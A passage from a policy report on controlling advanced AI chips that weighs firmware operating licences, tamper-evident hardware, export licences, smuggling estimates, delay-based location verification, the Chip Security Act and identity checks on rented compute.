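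Within weeks of launching the mining limit, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it on some cards. Signature checks do not protect against a mistake by the company that signs. Petrie makes the same point about licensing. If a signed release has a flaw, a chip that has not yet updated past that release can keep running it indefinitely.

A chip can also enforce its licence perfectly while the wrong person uses it. A front company could ship chips abroad and keep applying for their licences, which the chips would accept. The regulator would have to discover the lie some other way, for example by visiting the declared address and counting the chips. Once it knew which chips were missing, it could stop licensing them without knowing where they were.

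### Security modules and changeable rules

Petrie built partly on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The report proposes a dedicated security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would let the chip operate only if its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the chip had a current one. Forcing updates would close the gap Petrie identified, because owners could not keep using a flawed version. Governments could also have the modules installed well before they decided to require licences, and then act quickly if needed.

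CNAS wants to introduce the technology in stages. Firmware licences would come first, as an extra precaution on exports to places where smuggling is likely. The next chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that interference would leave permanent marks, and later ones would be tamper-proof. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari, citing the same research, adds four years for the new chips to become widespread.

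*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also blow enough fuses to ruin the AI chip.

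Because the guarantee processor handles all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, it could enforce rules about the computations the chip runs. It might require a licence only for computations above a certain size, or stop a large training run that skipped a required safety test. The owner, a regulator or a group of governments could set these rules and change them later. The processor would block the chip unless it installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months, so an owner who cut the chip off from updates to avoid a new rule would lose the use of it.

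This flexibility makes the check harder to verify. Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor was that people must be able to analyse and test all of it. A program that compares a few numbers in a licence might meet that condition. A processor that interprets changing rules about AI training has much more to test, and every update requires further testing. Petrie and colleagues would make the whole design open source so that rival governments could examine it. That would help people find mistakes but wouldn't make the design smaller.

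Petrie has also designed a much simpler alternative, which Ansari describes. Thousands of tiny security blocks, spread across the chip, would each check licences and control one piece of the chip's essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to deal with many blocks instead of one. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for the defences that makers of bank cards and payment terminals have had to add to their chips.

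### Tampering by the owner

All these designs enforce the licence on hardware held by the person it is supposed to restrain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They thought even the H100's rollback protection, on which Petrie's design depends, was probably not secure enough.

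Scher and Thiergart rated each mechanism's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to design and put in place. "High" means no major technical obstacle remains, and "medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They have low confidence in most of the ratings, which assume a political effort like the US response to the September 11 attacks.

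Ansari's 2026 survey uses a different scale. "Near-term" means engineers could build something without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that rely on existing security features | Medium, 1–3 years | Near-term |
| Licences enforced by new hardware | Not rated | Requires R&D |
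| Sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-evident chips | High, 1–5 years | Not rated |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium, 1–5 years | Not rated |

The surveys roughly match Petrie's view that a basic version could come fairly soon, but they express much less confidence about a version that a government couldn't break. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, also lists protection against physical attack as an unsolved problem.

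Manufacturers designed today's chip security features for cloud computing, where the main danger is another customer on the same machine, not the chip's owner. Researchers have used physical attacks to extract attestation keys from commercial processors, and Intel treats such attacks as out of scope. Someone with a chip's attestation key can sign false statements in its name, so a regulator relying on attestation alone might believe the chip was running the licensing firmware when it wasn't.

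The damage from an attack depends on whether it has to be repeated for every chip. A firmware flaw or a stolen signing key could unlock all the chips at once. Physical attacks usually have to be done chip by chip, and Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips individually. He is more worried about a state inserting a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

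Ansari's conclusion about individual attacks depends on how much money and time each one takes. If a workshop could unlock a $30,000 chip for $3,000, it would have plenty of customers, and his argument would fail. If unlocking each chip took a specialist laboratory several weeks, very few people would bother.

Ansari favours tamper evidence, a standard that is easier for hardware to meet. Scher and Thiergart suggest seals, special packaging and security cameras, but note that somebody still has to act on what these reveal. A regulator could do so by refusing to renew a chip's licence.

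Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre. An inspector who picks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the owner had altered only 10, the chance would fall to about 26%, but 10 chips provide very little computing power. Random inspection therefore works best against the large-scale tampering that regulators care about most, provided that signs of tampering are hard to hide.

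A buyer of smuggled chips in a hostile country, however, will never let an inspector see the broken seals. The regulator can stop issuing licences for the missing chips, but whether that disables them depends on how well they resist attack.

### Chips that are already in use

New chips with licences would do nothing about the chips that people already own. Suppose the world's computing capacity doubles every year, every new chip needs a licence from now on, and no old chip retires. Starting from 15 million H100-equivalents, the total that the world passed by January 2026, capacity would develop like this:

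| Years after the rule starts | Total (millions) | Licensed (millions) | Unlicensed (millions) | Unlicensed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 3 | 120 | 105 | 15 | 12.5% |

Unlicensed capacity quickly becomes a smaller share of the total, but its amount doesn't fall. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a leading model requires more than 100,000 H100s, so 15 million would be enough for up to 150 clusters of that size. Most of those chips belong to large companies that would probably follow the rules, so the danger comes from chips that uncooperative actors already have or could buy second-hand.

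How much the old stock matters depends on what the licence is for. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If it kept growing fourfold a year, a leading run three years later would need 64 times as much, or 6.4 million H100-equivalents for a run of the same length. The old stock would be enough for only two such runs. Licences on new chips could therefore keep an uncooperative developer from matching the leaders fairly soon. They would do much less to stop someone from training a model as capable as today's, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed.

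Delay is expensive too. With capacity doubling every year, a rule that starts two years later leaves four times as much unlicensed hardware.

Some of the old chips will wear out, though they might become more valuable and stay in use longer because they need no licence. Petrie's firmware update could bring others into the scheme. A government could order owners to install it or make it a condition of easy approval for their next purchase, and a manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Those incentives work on companies that plan to keep buying from Nvidia, but someone with smuggled chips has no warranty or approval to lose. The calculation also assumes that every new chip carries the licence, but chips made outside US control would not.

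### The kill-switch dispute

A chip that stops when a regulator withholds a licence has what critics call a kill switch. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case against such controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. He called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He wrote that Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and that a single point of control over them would also be a single point of failure.

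Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its back door made people distrust it.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. The chip let the government read private messages, whereas the key that signs an operating licence doesn't give access to anyone's data. Reber also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but CNAS proposes an open licence, similar to a software product key. CNAS would apply it mainly to specialised data centre chips, not to those in scanners and radar sets. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. But hospitals and airports rent computing power from data centres, so a shutdown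 could still affect some of them.

An attacker's options depend on what they seized. In Petrie's design, a thief with the regulator's private key could issue licences but couldn't cancel them, so the theft would let barred chips run without shutting down any others. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block new licences until the stored ones ran out, so a chip with a month of licences in memory would survive a month-long attack. The guarantee processor is riskier in this respect, because whoever controlled its updates could change the rules for every chip. However, its design separates the mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

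The licensor might also abuse its power. A government could withhold licences from a political opponent's company or from an entire country during a trade dispute. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

The usual proposal is to divide the licensing power among several regulators or governments, but requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge while making the power to withhold them easier to abuse. Suppose three regulators each have a key. If any two signatures are enough, a thief must steal two keys to forge a licence, and two regulators must refuse to sign to stop a chip. If all three must sign, forgery takes three keys, but any one regulator can stop every chip by not signing. Each member of a group of rival governments that required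 unanimity would have that power.

Manufacturers also fear losing foreign customers, and even a suspected control can cause trouble. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia denied that it did. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports trade groups' warning that mandatory tracking alone would increase Chinese competitors' share of the world market. A licence that can stop a chip from working would give buyers more reason to choose another supplier.

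Petrie and CNAS reply that licences could open markets. If the US government trusted the mechanism, it could allow sales that export rules now forbid, and CNAS suggests promising manufacturers this access in advance to pay for their research. That would appeal to customers who can't buy the chips today, but it offers nothing to buyers in friendly countries who can already get them without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues also caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, and no current chip provides it.

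### Foster's plan for 2027

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, was planning a bill to require tracking of chips after their sale and to prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He now co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which the Senate may attach to its annual defence bill, but that act covers only the location of chips.

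Foster intends to propose a new bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before it connected, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could "of course" do what the Chip Security Act calls for. That assurance was about tracking, and Nvidia did not confirm it. The company's public position on kill switches is the one Reber set out.

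The bill's political prospects have improved. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so Foster will be in the majority when he introduces it, and the investigation of an Nvidia customer over suspected smuggling to China has increased support for tighter controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia has announced it will require some foreign cloud providers to verify where their chips are, but does not list operating licences among the safeguards.

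The check's effectiveness would depend largely on what "connecting" means in the bill. If a chip had to verify its licence only when it joined an outside network, an owner could avoid the check by running an isolated cluster. Under Petrie's design, the chips in that cluster would stop when their allowances ran out.

The bill would also have to account for the time needed to develop hardened chips. If manufacturers waited for a law in 2027 before starting serious work, CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years would put the first ones on sale between about 2028 and 2031. Every chip sold before then would add to the unlicensed stock, unless its owner installed the weaker firmware version.

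## Export licences and checks on where chips are

Operating licences for AI chips are still only a proposal. The United States currently uses export licences, which the seller needs before shipping. Each licence permits the seller to send specified goods to a specified customer.

### What the licensor examines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the licences. It decides which chips need one largely by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

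The exporter applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments then decide, according to The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023). Licences are generally valid for four years, and exporters never fully use many of them.

In January 2026 BIS changed its policy on two fairly advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It had presumed that it would refuse to let them go to China, and it now considers each application on its merits, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* explains. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describe the main conditions:

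- The sale must not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments to China must stay below half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.
- The licensee must document who ends up using the chips, restrict resale, and keep unauthorised outsiders from using them remotely.

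BIS can check some of this before anything ships, since a laboratory can test a chip and officials can add up volumes. But it has to rely heavily on the licensee's own records to check the promises about resale and remote use, which concern what happens later in a Chinese company's data centre.

### Why control weakens after delivery

Few chips go straight from the designer to the user. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University pointed out that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made outside the United States, so American officers have little chance to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

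Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of foreign organisations. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that someone can set up a shell company online in a few days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in any system that lists exclusions.

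CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An inspector who visited during the weeks the chips were there would have found all of them at their declared location.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that diverted shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). An intermediary relabels the chips, sends them on and disappears, leaving nobody to punish for breaking the terms of sale.

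BIS responded in November 2026 by extending its licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. The four Asian countries had been importing far more AI chips than expected for the size of their economies. The rule makes it harder for a new shell company in Malaysia to buy chips, but it is another check before delivery, and smugglers can look for a country it doesn't cover.

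### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The research behind CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That would be 2% to 11% of the world's AI compute at the time, or enough for about 3 to 16 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

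The estimates are uncertain because they include smuggling that nobody has detected. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips they moved gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS then use statistical models to estimate the undetected amount. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the true total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling went undetected, and a million if 90% did. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to illustrate how little anyone knows about undetected smuggling.

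Trade records capture only a small part of the smuggling. C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, searched for shipments and purchases that explicitly named restricted chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. It also found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought in about six months. These sums are far below the billions of dollars reported by CNAS, but smugglers have a strong incentive to describe the chips as something else, and the search would miss those shipments.

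In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter that contrasted this claim with criminal cases involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million of servers. By October 2026 the company had changed its position. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had.

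The newer claim refers only to diversion that someone has discovered, which makes it easier to defend. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI compute, and if that is even roughly right, the comparison with China's own capacity fails. Nvidia has not published its own estimate of undiscovered diversion, and it profits from a sale wherever the chip ends up.

### What the licensor allows

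Chinese companies can get advanced chips legally as well as by smuggling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the export of 879,868 of them to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had requested. Most were H200s and MI325Xs. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports the approved total, which comes from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026.

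The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it believes are backed by the Chinese military. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and an MI325X is somewhat faster, so the approvals came to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents in six months. That is near the middle of Epoch AI's range for everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. These chips would not count as leakage under the formula 1 − c × d, which covers only prohibited attempts, and eliminating smuggling would not have stopped them.

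Far fewer chips have arrived than BIS approved. About ten companies had clearance to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, Outlook India reports. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Beijing also decides which chips enter mainland China. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to allow them into the mainland. That stockpile is hard to reconcile with the committee's records, which listed the approved orders as not shipped. If the report is right, some of the chips may have arrived by other routes or after the records were compiled.

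Congress is considering taking some of this choice away from the administration. Eastland reports for Bloomberg that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification adds a check after delivery. White space radios find their position by GPS, but satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a determined owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes. Most proposals for chips therefore measure the time that a signal takes to reach the chip and come back:

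1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back.
3. The server uses the matching public key to confirm which chip signed the answer.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

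d = 200 × t ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and every device along the way adds delay.

This is precise enough to check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in less than about 20 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Checking a chip in Hanoi is much harder, because the city is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

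The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, gives the method's accuracy as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, which is possible only with a landmark server very close to the data centre. Checking only which country a chip is in requires far fewer servers, except near borders.

### Slower answers and stolen keys

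An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply. If a 10-millisecond reply goes out 20 milliseconds late, the chip's maximum possible distance grows from 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres. The owner can't make a chip look closer than it is, because a signal can't travel 3,000 kilometres through fibre and back in 10 milliseconds. Delay therefore only widens the area in which the chip might be, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an unusually wide area is itself a reason for suspicion.

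The distance limit depends on the signal speed assumed. Radio signals through air cover about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could keep a chip farther away than a limit based on fibre would allow. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, and a 10-millisecond round trip would then mean the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

The more serious weakness is that a smuggler might copy the chip's key. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer behind to reply to the server in its place. If the computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen for a signature, the reply arrives too late. If the smuggler has copied the key out of the chip, the computer can sign the number immediately, and the server will record the chip as still in Malaysia.

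In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware, which are harder to copy than a number. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A national scheme would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, including some whose owners were trying to pass them off as other chips.

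A smuggler would usually have to repeat the attack for every chip, as with physical attacks on operating licences. Location verification is therefore most useful against commercial smugglers, who would have to pay for attacks they don't currently need.

A chip can also respond to a location check only when someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it. Delay measurements give little information while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Much smuggling happens at that stage. The regulator would notice that a chip had never reported from its declared address, but could need weeks to tell whether the shipment had been diverted or was only late.

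### The cost of looking

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded in 2024 that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates running it would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million exported chips, even the higher figure is only $12.50 a year per chip, and a chip can cost $30,000. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented Google servers, so a regulator might not have to install many of its own.

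*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, compared this approach with the alternatives on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay measurement and physical inspection met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a location from network connections fell short on security.

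They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement in any scenario. The result is fairly strong because it holds across so many assumptions, but it covers only cost per detection. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter. A smuggler who had copied a key would defeat delay measurement, but an inspector could still find an empty rack.

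That is a good reason to combine delay measurement with a small number of physical inspections, as the summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends. An inspector could visit the sites whose chips have stopped responding, and check a few others at random for copied keys.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

By December 2025, Nvidia had a working version of Fleet Intelligence, an optional program that customers could install to monitor the health of their chips. It could also estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than earlier models. Nvidia confirmed that the software could identify a chip's country but would not say whether it could help against smuggling, Infobae reports.

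An optional tool does little against uncooperative actors, because a smuggler won't install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

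According to CBS News, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Even if all were Blackwells, each with a little over twice the peak speed of an H100, they would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. The new requirement should raise that share, but it applies only to specialised cloud providers and not to other buyers, such as a shell company that orders through a reseller.

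Nvidia also has to enforce the requirement itself by refusing to supply any provider that switches the software off, but that won't deter a company set up to make one large purchase and then disappear.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make verification a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). It covers the high-performance chips in export-rule categories 3A090 and 4A090 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

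The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Delay measurement would qualify, as would periodic audits at the buyer's site or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The department would also write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.

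Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's version with the original and found that most of the deadlines had slipped:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reporting of diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
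| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. The rules would cover a chip already abroad only if someone moved or sold it again.

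Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so a company could prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports this objection, since the smuggler there had filled a data centre to pass inspection. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules. It will also have to decide how much evidence a certification must contain. A company's statement about its own inventory would be far easier to falsify than a signed reply to a landmark server.

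### Objections from the industry

Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025 and asked for a full feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and puts the burden on companies that already obey the rules. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the mechanisms would give attackers a new target, and argues that passing the measure as part of the defence bill has prevented a proper debate.

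The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already send their owners data on temperature and power use, and that adding location takes only a software update. Companies would hold the location data and contact the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centres that keep their chips off outside networks could use audits instead. Supporters also consider the demand for testing at a global scale circular, because nobody can run such a test without first deploying the system.

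Nvidia's announcement has weakened the claim that tracking is unworkable, because the company now plans to make foreign customers use the kind of tool that its trade association had described as untested eight months earlier. The objection that tracking burdens honest companies is stronger, since they will install the software and pay for the audits while smugglers look for ways round both. However, the cost per chip seems small.

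Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to include the act in the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion, and his was the last consent needed. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### When a chip stops answering

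Under the Chip Security Act, a chip that fails a location check keeps working. The bill says it doesn't require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A smuggler who disconnects a chip from the landmark servers triggers an alert but can still use the chip's full computing power.

Location checks are still useful for directing investigations. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. The checks would let it set aside the chips that are very probably where they should be and concentrate on the rest.

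Many of the other chips that go offline will do so for innocent reasons. If BIS tracked a million chips and 1% were offline on a given day because of repairs, a move or a network fault, it would have 10,000 to explain. The bill also gives companies a reasonable time to fix a faulty mechanism before they report it. A consignment of 2,400 chips that went offline together at one address would still stand out, but the same number would be much harder to spot if 50 went offline at each of 48 addresses.

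By the time an investigator arrives, the chips may be in China and the shell company closed. BIS can then make the next shipment more difficult by tracing the reseller, refusing it further licences and watching for the same people under another name, but it can't recover the chips already shipped.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in a Singapore server might be running regional services for an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would respond to the landmark server the same way in either case.

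## Identity checks on rented computing power

A company that rents AI chips sends its programs and data over a network to the provider's data centre and gets the results back. Because the chips stay in the data centre, the customer can't open their casings, copy their keys or ship them to another country. The provider can also end the rental in seconds by closing the account, whereas an exporter loses control of a chip at delivery.

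A provider can enforce a refusal because it controls the computers, much as a phone network can refuse to connect a phone. But a customer can still lie about its identity, rent through someone else, or find a provider that doesn't ask. Cutting off an account also can't undo what the customer has already done with it. A developer that has downloaded saved copies of a half-trained model can resume training from the last copy with another provider.

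### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this also applies to their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Many Chinese AI developers rented computing power instead and trained their models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

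ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train leading models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and its previous model gave an overall share of more than a third. Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites with links to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of it is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

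Lawyers and data centre operators widely treated these rentals as lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts earlier BIS advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that rule did not expressly cover a chip that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used it remotely.

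In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A provider could read the warning as not restricting ordinary commercial training.

### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the main early case for checking who rents compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. Under their scheme, a government would set a compute threshold high enough to cover only developers of the most advanced models, and would update it as the technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold,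 keep records, report high-risk cases, and refuse service if the government ordered it. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than banning chip exports, since a provider can turn away one customer without depriving a whole country of hardware.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however little they rented, and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it to the department within 15 days.

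The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty, but the identity checks rested on an older order from Trump's first term.

### A check step by step

Suppose a company asks a Malaysian data centre for 2,000 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives data centres practical advice on screening such a customer, and a full check would go roughly like this:

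1. **Identity.** The provider collects the company's name, address and registration papers, and confirms that the person signing has authority to act for it.
2. **Ownership.** It traces who owns and controls the company, up to the ultimate parent.
3. **Intended use.** The customer states what it will run, including any model training, and for whom. The contract forbids resale and use by barred companies, and gives the provider the right to audit.
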